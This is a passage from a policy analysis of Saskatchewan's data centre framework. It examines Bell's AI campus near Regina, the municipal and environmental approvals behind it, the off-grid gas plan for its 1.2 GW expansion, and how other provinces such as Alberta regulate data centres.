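Telecom experience only roughly predicts whether an applicant will finish a project. Telephone companies know how to run networks and keep equipment working around the clock, but a new applicant also has to finance a very large building, sign tenants and arrange a gas plant. Bell had little experience at this scale. It sold 13 data centre sites to the American company Equinix in 2020, and its first AI Fabric facility, in Kamloops, British Columbia, has a capacity of 7 MW. The other AI sites on Bell's list, including Kamloops, add up to about 60 MW, a fifth of the first phase near Regina. A strict requirement for experience with large AI data centres would have excluded Bell's project near Regina, which Harrison treats as the model.

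If officials took "telecom" literally, only a few companies would qualify, such as Bell, Telus, Rogers and the province's own SaskTel. Telus is a realistic candidate because the Government of Canada (2026) announced in May that it was advancing work with the company under its programme for large sovereign data centres. But the rule would exclude Canadian data centre specialists, pension funds and First Nations' development companies unless they joined a telecom company. It would also count against cloud firms such as ThinkOn and Buzz, which could offer hospitals a service outside the reach of US orders.

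The experience principle also works against the ownership principle. Many of the companies with the longest record of building very large data centres are American, so fewer Canadian applicants will qualify if officials set a stricter standard for experience.

Financial tests would deal with speculative projects more directly. Texas makes customers that want 75 MW or more pay their connection costs and post financial security, according to Hiatt. Saskatchewan could ask for a deposit, signed leases and a gas supply contract, which a well-funded newcomer could provide but a speculator probably couldn't. It could also let newcomers hire companies with the experience they lack. Bell has done this near Regina, where Bird Construction is managing construction and the American tenants will supply the computers.

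## How applications are received and decided

Under the sixth principle, Crown Investments Corporation and the Ministry of Trade and Export Development run a single intake for data centre proposals. Harrison told reporters that companies will be able to "formally submit interest" in a project and that the government will send them a response based on the six principles. Blakes noted that details of the procedure were still to come.

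A company that receives a favourable response still needs permission from the local council, SaskPower's consent to its power plant, and perhaps one or two environmental reviews before it can build.

| Step | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a proposal | Company, to CIC and the trade ministry | Promised; details unknown |
| Judging it against the six principles | CIC and the trade ministry | Principles published; scoring unknown |
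| Response to the company | CIC and the trade ministry | Promised; deadline and legal effect unknown |
| Zoning and development permit | Rural municipality, town or city | Published in planning law and local bylaws |
| Provincial environmental review | Company first, then the environment ministry | Published |
| Federal environmental review | Impact Assessment Agency of Canada | Published |
| Consent to private generation | SaskPower | Law published; criteria and terms unknown |
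| Appeal against the province's response | No body named | Unknown |

The order of the steps is also unknown. Bell applied for rezoning a month before the province announced its project, but the company in Moose Jaw lost its bid for electricity before the city ruled on its permit. A later applicant could pay for months of local planning work before learning that CIC prefers another applicant.

A single intake should still help companies, which otherwise have to approach several ministries and Crown corporations separately. Blakes also expects it to put every applicant through the same review. But both bodies in charge have an interest in approving applications, because the trade ministry's job is to attract investment and CIC's companies sell services to data centres. The Ministry of Environment has no announced role in the intake.

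### The legal force of the framework

The framework is a policy rather than a law. The government says its principles will "guide the assessment" of future projects, CJWW reported. Officials can depart from such a policy when they see good reason, and the government can change it without a vote in the legislature.

A company that CIC rejected would therefore not break the law by continuing with its plans. It would probably fail, though, because SaskPower reports to the same minister and could refuse to consent to the power plant. The framework has practical force because the province controls the utilities, as it did before it wrote the framework's principles.

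The government has not published a scoring system, a deadline for responses, a requirement to give reasons or an appeal process. According to CJME, Harrison said officials would judge each proposal on its merits and be very discerning. This approach has some advantages, since companies can tailor applications to a points system, and a fixed formula might reject an unusual but worthwhile project. But officials could keep this discretion and still tell a rejected company which principle it had failed.

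A rejected company could ask the province's Court of King's Bench to review the decision. Canadian courts can set aside a government decision that is unreasonable or that officials reached unfairly. The case would be hard to win because the company could not point to any published criteria or procedure that officials had ignored. The government could also argue that it was choosing a commercial partner, a kind of decision courts are reluctant to review, and its phrase "preferred partners" would support that argument.

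### The applications since August

By early December 2026, no approval or refusal of any of the more than 30 applications in the queue had become public. The government has not said whether companies already in the queue must apply again, or when they will hear back. McNeil (2026) reported in *Data centres not yet on tap in northern Sask* that the government also did not release the proposed locations.

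The number is a poor guide to how many data centres Saskatchewan might get. These companies approached the province before it had an intake process, so their applications may range from a detailed plan to a written inquiry about power. Any company that had hoped to use SaskPower's grid must now also find a power plant, and some will presumably drop out.

The reeves (elected heads) of two rural municipalities around Prince Albert, in the centre of the province, told McNeil they had received no applications. A company could still have proposed a site there, because the applications in the queue went to the province and the six principles don't require CIC to tell a council about a proposed site in its area.

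Since August, the government has publicly backed only one data centre project, Bell's expansion. When a radio host asked Harrison in September whether it was a done deal, he answered that the project "is going forward", according to 650 CKOM's *Power, jobs and costs* (2026). Bell says on its website that it is not a done deal, because the company still needs approvals and a commercial agreement with a tenant. Harrison may have meant only that the province supports the expansion, but a council will find it harder to treat its own decision as open once the minister has spoken as if the matter were settled.

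### What stays with municipalities

Municipalities still decide on development permits. The province also left public consultation to them. BNN Bloomberg reported that rural municipalities can consult residents and judge a site's suitability through "discretionary use" approvals.

A zoning bylaw lists the permitted and discretionary uses of land in each district. If a use is permitted and meets the bylaw's standards, the municipality must issue the permit. If it is discretionary, the council notifies neighbours, decides the case itself and can attach conditions. Under Saskatchewan's planning law, a company cannot appeal a council's refusal to rezone land or allow a discretionary use, but it can appeal conditions it considers excessive. In principle, a rural council can therefore stop a project that the province wants.

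Both municipal associations welcomed the framework, with different emphases. Bill Huber, president of the Saskatchewan Association of Rural Municipalities (SARM), said rural municipalities (RMs) would "continue to exercise their established planning and development authorities". He told reporters that consultation "should be left to the RMs". He considers land use and environmental impact the largest concerns, and wants developers to respect setbacks so that data centres are not built next to farmyards.

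Randy Goulden, president of the Saskatchewan Urban Municipalities Association (SUMA), said municipalities "must have a seat at the table" as the province implements the framework. SUMA had also pressed for openness about applicants, water, power, light pollution and land use. Huber was content that councils would keep their existing powers, but Goulden also wanted municipalities to have influence over the provincial stage of the process, which the six principles do not provide.

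A small council may struggle to use its powers well. SARM has no guide or formal process for councils that receive a data centre application, McNeil reported, though Huber urges them to understand the full impact before deciding. Councils also have a financial incentive to approve. Ray Orb, then reeve of the RM of Sherwood, guessed that Bell's site might bring in $1 million a year in property tax, compared with about $1,000 when it was farmland. Nobody had yet assessed the property, and Orb stressed that his figure was only an illustration, but even a tenth of it would be 100 times the tax on the farmland.

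### How Sherwood approved the Bell campus

The public learned of the project in February 2026 through Bell's rezoning application, according to Longo and Hurlbert. On 16 March the Government of Saskatchewan announced that construction should begin that spring, although the council had not yet voted.

Days later, most of the council resigned, leaving three of seven members, too few to hold a valid meeting. A Canadian Press report carried by CKOM described the reasons as unspecified, so the timing doesn't prove anything about Bell or the province, though it invites suspicion. The province then appointed four people to the council. Orb, who had led SARM for years, became interim reeve.

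On 20 April the reconstituted council voted unanimously for the development agreement. Nearly 100 people protested outside the municipal office while the council met in a room with restricted seating, according to iPhone in Canada's *Bell’s $12 Billion AI Hub Greenlit in Saskatchewan Despite Heavy Backlash* (2026), which drew on CTV's reporting. The George Gordon First Nation member who later wrote the *Formal Request for Designation* attended the meeting and said that the rezoning bylaw went from first reading to final approval in less than an hour, and that technical problems kept many people from following the session.

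Saskatchewan's municipal law allows a council to give a bylaw all three readings at one meeting only if every member present agrees, so any one member could have forced a delay until another meeting. The vote was unanimous, so the remaining elected members supported the project too. But they could not have held the vote without the appointees, who had been in office for only days. The appointees could have put off the most contentious item on the agenda until residents had had more time.

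The First Nation member also wanted to speak about the Crown's duty to consult, but was escorted out of the meeting first. This constitutional duty requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could affect their rights. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled in 2012 that municipalities do not owe the duty. If Saskatchewan's courts take the same view, the province cannot meet its obligations by leaving consultation to rural councils. Whether the duty applied to Bell's site would depend on how the project affected treaty rights.

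Local voters had only a limited chance to respond in November. Five of the seven seats were open, but three had only one candidate each, according to Cairns (2026) in *Three acclamations, two contested seats in RM of Sherwood elections*. Carl Husum succeeded Orb as reeve unopposed, and two councillors also took their seats without a vote. Only Divisions 2 and 3 had contests on 9 November. Sherwood now has a full council again, as do rural municipalities across the province according to Maxwell (2026) in *Winners announced after local RM elections*. The elections came too late to affect the first phase, which was already under construction.

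### Water, drainage and noise

John Watson of Bell complained in August that everyone he met in a Regina taxi thought the site would use millions of litres of water. That would be true of many data centres. A conventional cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 2.4 megajoules. Removing 300 MW of heat this way would take about 125 litres a second, or 11 million litres a day.

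Bell's closed loop avoids this evaporation. The company says in its proposal that the water connection will be sized only for domestic use and fire protection. This is only partly reassuring, because a connection built for firefighting can carry a large flow.

Longo and Hurlbert call for the permit to require the closed loop, which would stop a future owner from adding evaporative cooling to free up power for more chips. Air cooling uses more electricity than evaporation, especially on hot days, and the site's power supply is fixed. The incentive to switch would be weaker in Regina than in Texas.

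It is unclear whether later applicants must use a closed-loop water system, a choice the province left to Bell. McNeil listed such a system among the framework's requirements, but Blakes' account of the six principles contains no rule on water.

Neighbours also worried about groundwater and drainage, which the cooling design does little to address. Fifty millimetres of rain puts about 32,500 cubic metres of water on a 65-hectare site. Farmland absorbs much of that water, but roofs and pavement shed nearly all of it onto the land downhill.

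Sherwood did set a numeric limit on noise. The development permit caps sound at 72 decibels, and Bell is building an earth berm that Orb expected to be about as high as the buildings. The cap is much looser than residents had reason to expect. According to a municipal report that 620 CKRM quoted before construction, sound at the property boundary would "remain consistent with existing ambient conditions". Ambient sound in open country at night is usually 30 to 40 decibels.

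How much the cap protects neighbours depends on where the municipality measures the sound. A limit of 72 decibels would be fairly strict next to the cooling fans but lenient at the edge of the site. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 72 decibels at a boundary 400 metres from the middle of the site would be about 60 at a house 1.6 kilometres from the middle. The berm, the ground and the air would reduce that further, perhaps by 10 decibels or more. Alberta's utilities regulator generally limits power plants to about 40 decibels at night at rural homes.

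### Who decides on a provincial environmental assessment

A developer first decides for itself whether the law requires it to seek approval. The Saskatchewan Ministry of Environment's *Technical Proposal Guidelines* (2021) are meant to help it do this before contacting the ministry. If the answer is unclear, the developer may ask for a ministerial determination, a formal ruling on the project's status.

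The Environmental Assessment Act requires approval for any project that is likely to do at least one of six things:

- affect a unique, rare or endangered feature of the environment;
- use so much of a provincial resource that others cannot use it;
- create pollution or waste that no other law regulates;
- cause widespread public concern about environmental change;
- use new resource technology that could cause significant environmental change;
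- have a significant impact on the environment, or make necessary another project that would.

Bell's first phase went ahead without an assessment. The environment ministry confirmed this in a statement and said that whether a project needs one depends on its "nature, scale, and potential environmental effects", CTV News reported in *Sask. NDP continues to demand gov't transparency surrounding Bell AI data centre*. The ministry did not explain why the rules did not apply to the campus, according to Money.ca.

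Bell could argue that grid-connected buildings with sealed cooling pollute little on site. Opponents could point to the protest as a sign of public concern, and to the coal units that SaskPower is refurbishing as the further project that Bell's demand helped make necessary. A published determination would have shown how the ministry weighed these points, but a company that concludes it needs no approval doesn't have to ask for a determination.

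Bell says its expansion requires a provincial assessment "before operations". Under the Act, a developer needs the minister's approval earlier, before proceeding with the project at all. The difference matters to neighbours because an assessment after construction can change how a plant runs but has little influence over whether or where it is built.

### The federal refusal of June 2026

Opponents of the first phase also asked for a federal review. Data centres do not enter federal review automatically, but the environment minister can designate one for review on request. The minister received two requests, which the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada lists under 8 May and 15 May 2026. The First Nation member asked for construction to stop while the federal government considered the request, and for an inquiry into Sherwood's approval process.

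The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, to which the minister had delegated the decision, refused the request on 5 June. Under the Impact Assessment Act, the minister cannot designate a project for federal review once it has "substantially begun". The agency's *Vice-President's response* noted that pile testing and ground clearing had started on 21 April, the day after the council's vote, and that major earthworks and grading had followed. It also listed the berm and sound barriers, which were Bell's answer to the noise complaints, among the completed or continuing work.

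The agency decided only that the law no longer allowed a designation, and did not rule on whether the project would harm water, treaty rights or anything else. The first request reached the minister 17 days after work began, and construction continued for another four weeks before the decision. Opponents would have had a good chance only if they had requested a designation before the council voted, when the project had been public for about two months and might still have been rejected locally.

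Later applicants may find federal review harder to avoid. A company that builds its own large gas plant must enter the federal process because of the plant, even if no one requests a review. The own-power principle could therefore bring more environmental scrutiny to large data centres than the rest of the framework does. A project that used several smaller plants or bought wind power might still avoid federal review.

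### The opposition's criticism and Harrison's reply

Brittney Senger criticized the framework's length, calling it a "six-point infographic", and its timing. Harrison had said the guidelines had been in use for months, so Senger asked why the government had not shared them and whether the Moose Jaw data centre had violated them, Cairns reported. Her challenge is fair, because a company cannot design a project to meet principles it has never seen, and residents cannot check whether the government followed them.

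According to Cairns, she also cited Orb, who had acknowledged that the public clearly did not know what was happening. Orb is the reeve who defended the project at the April meeting, so the remark carries more weight than the same complaint from an opposition politician.

Harrison replied that the government had taken the public's feedback into account and that there was "broad support" for its direction. He said it had worked closely with chambers of commerce, municipal governments, SARM and SUMA. Both associations confirmed to McNeil that the province had consulted them before it released the framework. But Harrison's answer concerns a general policy, on which organisations can speak for their members. The people outside Sherwood's municipal office wanted a say on a particular site, and the framework leaves that decision to local councils, such as the one that had just approved the site.

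The New Democrats also demanded the analysis behind the government's $12 billion forecast, and they planned town hall meetings in Moose Jaw and Saskatoon. On 15 September, a day after Bell announced its expansion, they called for a moratorium on data centres.

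## The first test: Bell's expansion to 1.2 gigawatts

Bell's first phase was exempt from the framework, so its expansion is the first publicly known project that has to meet all six principles. On 14 September 2026, eighteen days after Harrison released the framework, Bell and the province announced the expansion at a Toronto investment summit that Prime Minister Mark Carney attended. The plan would add up to 900 MW to the 300 MW under construction, for a total of up to 1.2 GW. Bell also promised a head office in the Regina area for Bell AI Fabric, its AI data centre business.

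*Bell AI data centre project near Regina to quadruple in size* (Prisciak, 2026) cited the province as saying that the project had quadrupled, but so far only its planned size has. Bell and the government signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding, and Bell Canada warned investors that there was "no assurance that the expansion will occur". *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* (Friesen, 2026) reported that the project still lacked customers, power and approvals.

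### Who would pay the $50 billion

Bell says total investment could exceed $50 billion once the whole campus is built. The figure includes the tenants' computers and the power plant. The federal government's figure, which Robert quotes, is "up to $52.5 billion". Bell's announcement gave no breakdown. The table gives a rough one based on the costs of the first phase, assuming that the expansion costs as much per megawatt as that phase and that the gas plant costs as much per megawatt as SaskPower's Aspen plant.

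| Part of the project | Who pays | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase buildings | Bell | $1.7 billion |
| First-phase computers | Cerebras and CoreWeave | $10 billion |
| Expansion buildings | Bell | $5 billion |
| Expansion computers | Tenants not yet named | $30 billion |
| Gas plant | Bell and an unnamed operator | $4 billion |

These add up to about $51 billion, so the official figures appear to be four times the cost of the first phase, plus the cost of a gas plant. Tenants would pay nearly four-fifths of the total.

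Bell's part would still strain its finances. The new buildings alone would cost $5 billion, more than twice the $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion in free cash flow that its parent, BCE, expects for 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *BCE Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that BCE's capital spending rose 49% in the third quarter to pay for the first phase and its American fibre network. Particle.news' *Bell to Build $1.7 Billion, 300‑Megawatt AI Data Centre Near Regina* reports that Bell expects the first phase to bring in about $250 million in free cash flow a year. At that rate, the first phase would take 20 years to cover the cost of the new buildings. Bell will probably need lenders or partners, and some may be foreign.

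Bell says it has not requested or received subsidies from the province or any municipality, and will pay for its own utility connections. If those payments cover the lines and pipeline the Crown corporations are building, they address part of Beveridge's complaint about the first phase.

Bell also estimates that it and its partners will pay $3 billion in provincial sales tax. That is Saskatchewan's 6% rate applied to $50 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that everything on the site is taxed, including the chips. The same calculation on the first phase's $12 billion gives $720 million, exactly the provincial revenue the government forecast in March. Most of the money would therefore come from tenants when they buy computers, and the province would not collect it if Bell found no tenants.

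### The largest investment in whose history?

Sources conflict on how the expansion ranks among past investments. Bell's release called it the largest capital investment in Saskatchewan's history. paNOW's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026) reported that the province called it the largest private investment in Canada's history. The Canadian Press article *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit* (Karadeglija, 2026) attributed a weaker claim to the province, that it was one of the largest in Saskatchewan's history.

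If Bell and its tenants build the whole campus, it will hold Saskatchewan's record for investment in a single project. BHP budgeted about $14 billion for its Jansen potash mine when it approved the mine's two stages, less than a third of Bell's figure.

It is doubtful that Bell's expansion would set a Canadian record for project cost. LNG Canada, a gas export project in British Columbia, was priced at $40 billion when its owners approved it in 2018. That is roughly $50 billion in 2026 prices, about the same as Bell's project. Bell has also not made a final decision to build, as LNG Canada's owners had. If proposals count, the $70 billion Wonder Valley data centre project in Alberta is larger than either.

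Such rankings were already imprecise in March, when World-Spectator reporter Taylor called the $12 billion first phase the third-largest investment in Canadian history. LNG Canada, Jansen and the Fort Hills oil sands mine all cost more.

### What Bell had secured by December

Bell has made the most progress on land. MobileSyrup's *Bell wants to buy nearly 900 acres* (2026) cites municipal documents showing the company's plans to buy farmland. The site is just south of the first campus, according to Smith's *Site plan for Bell AI data centre expansion near Regina revealed* (2026). At 895 acres (362 hectares), it is more than five times as large as the first campus. Bell says a large portion will remain cropland and that the farm families can lease it back.

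Sherwood's council rezoned the land on 5 November. The vote was unanimous and took place four days before the municipal election (Robert, 2026, *Saskatchewan’s Not Losing Democracy. We’re Just Now Used to Living Without It*). It approved the land use but not construction or operations (Blake, 2026, *Bell’s Massive AI Data Centre Expansion Clears Key Vote Near Regina*).

The province had appointed four of the seven council members then in office. Erika Ritchie, the New Democrats' critic for government relations, objected that a largely appointed council was making decisions that would "pave the way" for the next ones, according to *NDP questions timing of rezoning vote for Bell AI data centre* (Cairns, 2026). Bell defends the earlier process by saying that an elected council rezoned the first site in February, which conflicts with the George Gordon First Nation member's account of a bylaw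 that passed in under an hour in April. That defence doesn't apply to the expansion, because a council with an appointed majority approved that rezoning. Nothing in the public record explains why the vote could not wait a week.

Opposition had spread beyond Sherwood by then. Regina's city council debated the campus for nearly seven and a half hours in October and voted 5–4 to seek more information about its effects (Conroy, 2026, *Regina council backs closer scrutiny of Bell AI data centre expansion*). Chief Rodger Redman of the Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation wrote to Bell that the campus stood on the nation's unceded traditional territory (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *BCE reports operating revenue totalled $6.18B in third quarter*). Bibic told analysts that Bell had to address such concerns but that the community in and around Regina was "very supportive actually", though the council's one-vote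 margin suggests the public was more divided.

Bell had announced no tenant for the expansion by early December, and it says it will not build without one. The expansion also needs a provincial environmental assessment, and the gas plant will probably need a federal review.

All the construction so far belongs to the first phase. In mid-September, John Watson of Bell put the workforce at about 450 (Cairns, 2026, *Bell touts Saskatchewan AI expansion as jobs, investment grow*). All four buildings were taking shape by 1 October (Quintet, 2026, *Bell’s Saskatchewan AI Data Centre Takes Shape Ahead of 2027 Opening*). By early November, Bibic put the number of workers at more than 1,100. Bell still expects to open the first data hall in the first half of 2027.

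### A gas plant on another site

The first 300 MW will come from SaskPower's grid. For the other 900 MW, Bell plans an off-grid gas plant at "a separate Saskatchewan site". Bell and what it calls an "experienced third-party operator partner" would fund the plant, and the partner would build and run it. Bell has not named the partner or the location. It is working on the site and the pipeline route with SaskPower, SaskEnergy and TransGas, SaskEnergy's pipeline subsidiary.

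The plant's 900 MW capacity would equal 26 to 35% of the average demand on SaskPower's system, depending on the season, and would be nearly two and a half times that of the new Aspen plant. At full load it would emit about 2.8 to 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Bell's announcement does not make clear whether 900 MW is the data centre's demand or the plant's total capacity. Suppose again that the owner buys 50 MW generators that are each out of service 5% of the time. To supply a steady 900 MW with less than an hour's shortfall a year, it would need 25 of them, or 1,250 MW. At Aspen's cost per megawatt, that would cost almost $6 billion, compared with about $4 billion for 900 MW of capacity. A 300 MW data centre needs proportionally more spare capacity, so the own-power rule favours very large projects.

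Putting the plant elsewhere also means carrying its power to Sherwood. A private line would need SaskPower's consent, because the utility's exclusive right covers transmission. If SaskPower carried the power on its own network, the expansion would no longer be off-grid. If the campus depended on a single line and a storm brought it down, the campus would lose its supply however many spare generators the plant had.

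Bell could build a second line, put backup generators at the campus, or reserve backup power from SaskPower. Reserving backup for the full 900 MW would cost about $190 million a year at the current tariff. It would also require SaskPower to keep capacity ready, which would be hard to reconcile with Bell's promise of "no burden on the grid". Bell has not said which form of backup it will use.

The separate site also complicates the assurances about water. Moe said the facility would use less water than a hockey rink or golf course, according to paNOW's *Premier Moe says Sask. families won't pay* (2026). That is plausible for a data centre with sealed cooling, but an efficient 900 MW combined-cycle gas plant could evaporate around 16 million litres a day if it used cooling towers. Air cooling would avoid most of this but make the plant somewhat less efficient, and simple-cycle gas turbines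 need little water but burn more fuel.

The Pembina Institute, a Canadian clean energy think tank, warned in its statement *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity* that new fossil fuel generation for the campus risked raising emissions and power rates. The plant would certainly add emissions, but its effect on rates would probably be small, since SaskPower would not pay for it and it would use less than 1% of western Canada's gas production.

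### The expansion against the six principles

Bell says in its release that the project "aligns with" the framework. The table's assessment of the project is based on what was public in early December and on the assumption that Bell carries out its plans.

| Principle | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian ownership | Canadian-controlled landlord with a listed parent | Met on one reading |
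| Data and AI sovereignty | No tenants named and no share reserved for Canadians | Not yet knowable |
| Saskatchewan jobs and partnerships | About 4 jobs per MW with spinoffs, 1.5 without | Met on one reading |
| Operating experience | Long record in telecommunications | Met |
| Own power | Off-grid gas plant, but on a separate site | Met on one reading |
| Central intake | No public record of an application | Not yet knowable |

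Bell meets the framework's ownership principle if the principle covers only the landlord and allows some foreign shareholders. Saskatchewan's farmland law has a stricter test of Canadian ownership and would probably limit Bell to 10 acres without special permission. Bell wants 895 acres, so it may need an exemption from that law, even though the government presents it as a model for the ownership principle.

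The nationality of the gas plant's operator also matters. The best reason to prefer a Canadian landlord is that it could keep the power on during a dispute with the United States. If the company running the turbines were American, the US government might be able to order it to stop, and Bell's nationality would offer much less protection. The six principles do not require a Canadian power supplier.

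Moe promised that a Canadian company would store Canadian data under Canadian rules. Keeping that promise depends on the tenants, since US orders could reach data held by American ones. For the first phase, the province said Bell would reserve a significant portion of the computing for sovereign workloads, with "strict chain‑of‑custody and residency requirements", according to Insurance Business' *Bell announces $12‑billion AI data centre, 1,600 new jobs*. Bell's September release contains no such commitment for the additional 900 MW. In March, Bibic said sovereign workloads would come to Regina "as sovereign demand scales", according to CTV News. This suggests that Bell will fill the campus with whichever customers are ready first.

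Whether the expansion meets the jobs benchmark depends on which jobs officials count. Bell's release forecast up to 1,200 construction and technical jobs, up to 600 permanent roles and as many as 3,000 jobs elsewhere. Together these come to 4 jobs per megawatt, within Harrison's range of three to five. Without the 3,000 spinoff jobs, which Bell bases on "precedents in other markets", the figure falls to 1.5. The first phase came much closer to the benchmark without spinoffs, at 2.9, because construction crews don't grow in proportion to a campus built in stages.

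Bell later gave a range of 280 to 500 operating jobs, plus 100 at the head office. The operating jobs amount to 0.23 to 0.42 per megawatt, and the lower part of that range matches what researchers have found at American data centres. The head office jobs are a real addition, because those staff could work on Bell's sites across the country.

Bell has also published more about local content since the spring. It says 80% of the project's workers are from Saskatchewan, a Regina mill supplies the structural steel, and about 98% of construction spending so far has involved no US-made goods. But construction spending excludes the tenants' computers, which would make up most of the campus's cost.

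Experience is the easiest principle for Bell to satisfy, at least as Harrison worded it. Bell is a proven telecom operator but is less proven in data centres. It sold data centres to Equinix in 2020 and returned to the business only in May 2025, The Logic reported. Watson called AI Fabric a new business, 16 months old. Bell had not yet opened a data hall at the Regina campus when it proposed to quadruple the site.

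Whether Bell's plan meets the power principle depends on where the generators are. The written principle allows a partner's plant on another site, but Harrison's version does not. If the government accepts Bell's plan, it will in effect choose the written version, and later applicants could ask to use distant plants too, including wind farms.

Neither Bell nor the government has said that the expansion went through the central intake. Bell's release lists commitments that supposedly match the framework, but it leaves out the intake and operating experience and adds environmental stewardship, which is not one of the six principles. Watson said the head office had been important to Moe and Harrison as well as to Bell, which sounds like direct negotiation. It is also hard to believe that anyone prepared a plan of this size in the eighteen days after the intake launched. The ministers and Bell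 most likely agreed on the outline first. CIC could still assess the project formally before the province signs anything binding.

### A working policy or a private arrangement

The framework's supporters see the expansion as evidence that the own-power rule works as intended. Bell wanted 900 MW, did not get it from the grid, and offered to bring its own supply. Moe's message was that Bell would "bring their own" (Blake, 2026, *Saskatchewan Says Families Won’t Pay to Power Bell’s AI Fabric Expansion*). If SaskPower had to build the plant, it would need about $4 billion even without spare units, more than twice its record capital spending of the past financial year. Under Bell's plan, Bell and its partner bear that cost and the risk of losing the tenants.

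Critics suspect that the government fitted the rules to one company. Harrison released the framework at Bell's construction site after months of dealing with Bell. Less than three weeks later, the company announced a project that complied with it. The preference for Canadian ownership and telecom experience suits Bell better than almost any rival. When Harrison returned to the site on 1 October to promote its progress, the opposition again called on the province to consult before building (Simes, 2026, *Construction of Bell Canada’s AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up*).

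The own-power rule is evidence against the simplest version of this charge, because it makes Bell help pay for a power plant it did not need for the first phase. But SaskPower may have had no more power to offer, in which case the rule took little away from Bell. A more convincing complaint is that the principles are vague enough for ministers to declare almost any favoured project compliant. The test is whether a Canadian company with fewer political contacts gets the same flexibility about where its power comes from.

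Robert objects to the power plant itself, which she calls "the thin edge of a very thick wedge". She argues that no private plant in the province has supplied another company directly before, and that this one would have more than three times the capacity of the largest so far. She also points out that the campus would use more power than all of Saskatchewan's households. That is a fair measure of its size, but she is wrong to suggest that the grid has to carry the whole load, because three-quarters of the supply would be off-grid.

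The government is not selling any part of SaskPower, and the utility would lose no existing customer, so "privatisation" is a misleading word for this project on its own. Over time, though, the policy could change SaskPower's role. If private plants supply most of the large new customers, SaskPower will depend more on households, farms and older industries to pay for the grid.

An off-grid plant may not stay off-grid. If Bell's tenants left, the plant's owners would have 900 MW to sell, and SaskPower would be the obvious buyer. They might press the province to take over the plant or buy its output at a generous price. SaskPower could prevent this by stating in its consent that it has no duty to buy, or by setting a price in advance. Robert's complaint about secrecy is strongest here, because customers cannot tell whether such a clause exists unless SaskPower publishes the terms.

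## How other Canadian governments treat data centres

Saskatchewan's ministers will judge Bell's expansion under principles that they wrote and can reinterpret, while several other provinces have put at least some of their data centre rules into law. Most data centre rules in Canada are provincial because the constitution gives provinces control over power generation, land use and municipalities. The law firm BLG (2026) compared Alberta, Ontario, British Columbia and Quebec in July and found that the provinces differed most in how they decide which data centres get access to power.

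The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Government | Legal force | Access to power | Canadian ownership or data sovereignty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | Policy | Applicants supply their own | Ownership is the first of six principles | CIC and the trade ministry |
| Alberta | Regulation; siting bill introduced in November | Priority for applicants with their own generation | No ownership test in the grid rules | Grid operator and utilities regulator |
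| Ontario | Act of 2025; published criteria; more legislation coming | Grid power at full cost, with approval | Draft criteria prefer Canadian owners | Energy minister |
| British Columbia | Act and regulation | Bids for up to 400 MW | Sovereignty counts in scoring | BC Hydro |
| Manitoba | Two acts and a cabinet veto | Possible limits at peak times and extra charges | No announced role | Cabinet |
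| New Brunswick | Policy; changes to the law planned | Project must benefit the power system | Draft policy aimed to support sovereignty | Provincial government |
| Federal government | Voluntary principles | Companies should pay the costs they cause | "Strategic value" to Canada | Provinces and municipalities |

### Alberta's rules for bringing your own power

Alberta has over 90% of the data centre capacity planned in Canada, according to the law firm Lawson Lundell. The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the grid, has allocated all of the 1,200 MW it first offered to large new projects. It is now in a second stage, in which it wants developers to supply their own generation. Saskatchewan similarly gave Bell 300 MW and then stopped offering grid power, but Alberta has written down how its second stage works.

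Alberta's Data Centre Regulation, issued on 9 June 2026, covers data centres that need 75 MW or more. *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classes it creates. A "tethered" data centre has a dedicated power source, existing or planned, that can meet its maximum demand. A "bridged" data centre can use the grid for up to three years before it must have its own generation. Alberta has reserved 1,600 MW for bridged projects, more than five times what Bell's first phase will use, but the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) must process requests from tethered projects first.

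The regulation settles several points that Saskatchewan's own-power principle leaves open. The power source must cover the data centre's maximum demand, not just its annual consumption. Developers can contract for generation instead of building it, and Lawson Lundell notes that storage and underused existing plants can count. The three-year bridge also helps companies waiting for gas turbines.

When Alberta runs short of electricity, AESO cuts off bridged data centres first, then tethered ones, then other customers. This avoids much of the cost of the guaranteed backup that SaskPower offers, but it leaves data centres with the risk of losing power. Slipp and colleagues point out that developers are usually reluctant to accept that risk.

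AESO can also ask for proof of financing, zoning approval and control of the site before it gives a project access to the grid. These checks should remove speculative applications more reliably than Saskatchewan's experience principle.

Alberta will also charge a levy, set at 2% of a data centre's value according to BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres*. *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development* (Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a charge on grid-connected projects. A 2% levy on the full $12 billion value of Bell's first phase would be $240 million. But a profitable data centre can deduct the full levy from its provincial corporate income tax, according to BLG's *Alberta doubles down on data centre mandate*. The levy therefore works much like a minimum tax and mainly affects companies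 that report little profit in the province.

### Meta's campus north of Edmonton

Alberta's grid rules classify data centres by their power supply and don't consider who owns them. Meta's $13 billion project in Sturgeon County, a one-gigawatt campus with its own gas plant, would have a strong case under Saskatchewan's own-power principle but would fail the ownership principle because Meta is American.

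Local residents protested against the project in August. In November, Sturgeon County's mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, welcomed a provincial bill that addresses some of the complaints, but said the county would keep pressing for action on digital sovereignty and emissions.

The Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026) describes Bill 42, which the province introduced on 18 November. The bill and its regulations would keep data centres of 10 MW or more at least 600 metres from the nearest home, although municipalities could set other distances in some circumstances. They would also keep these data centres off Alberta's best farmland. A provincial standard would bring cooling water use close to zero, and developers would have to pay for their own power infrastructure. The bill would have the Alberta Utilities Commission, the province's utilities regulator, oversee major data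 centres, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large data centres* (2026).

The setback is similar to what Bill Huber of the Saskatchewan Association of Rural Municipalities wants developers to respect. In Saskatchewan, each council would have to impose its own setback.

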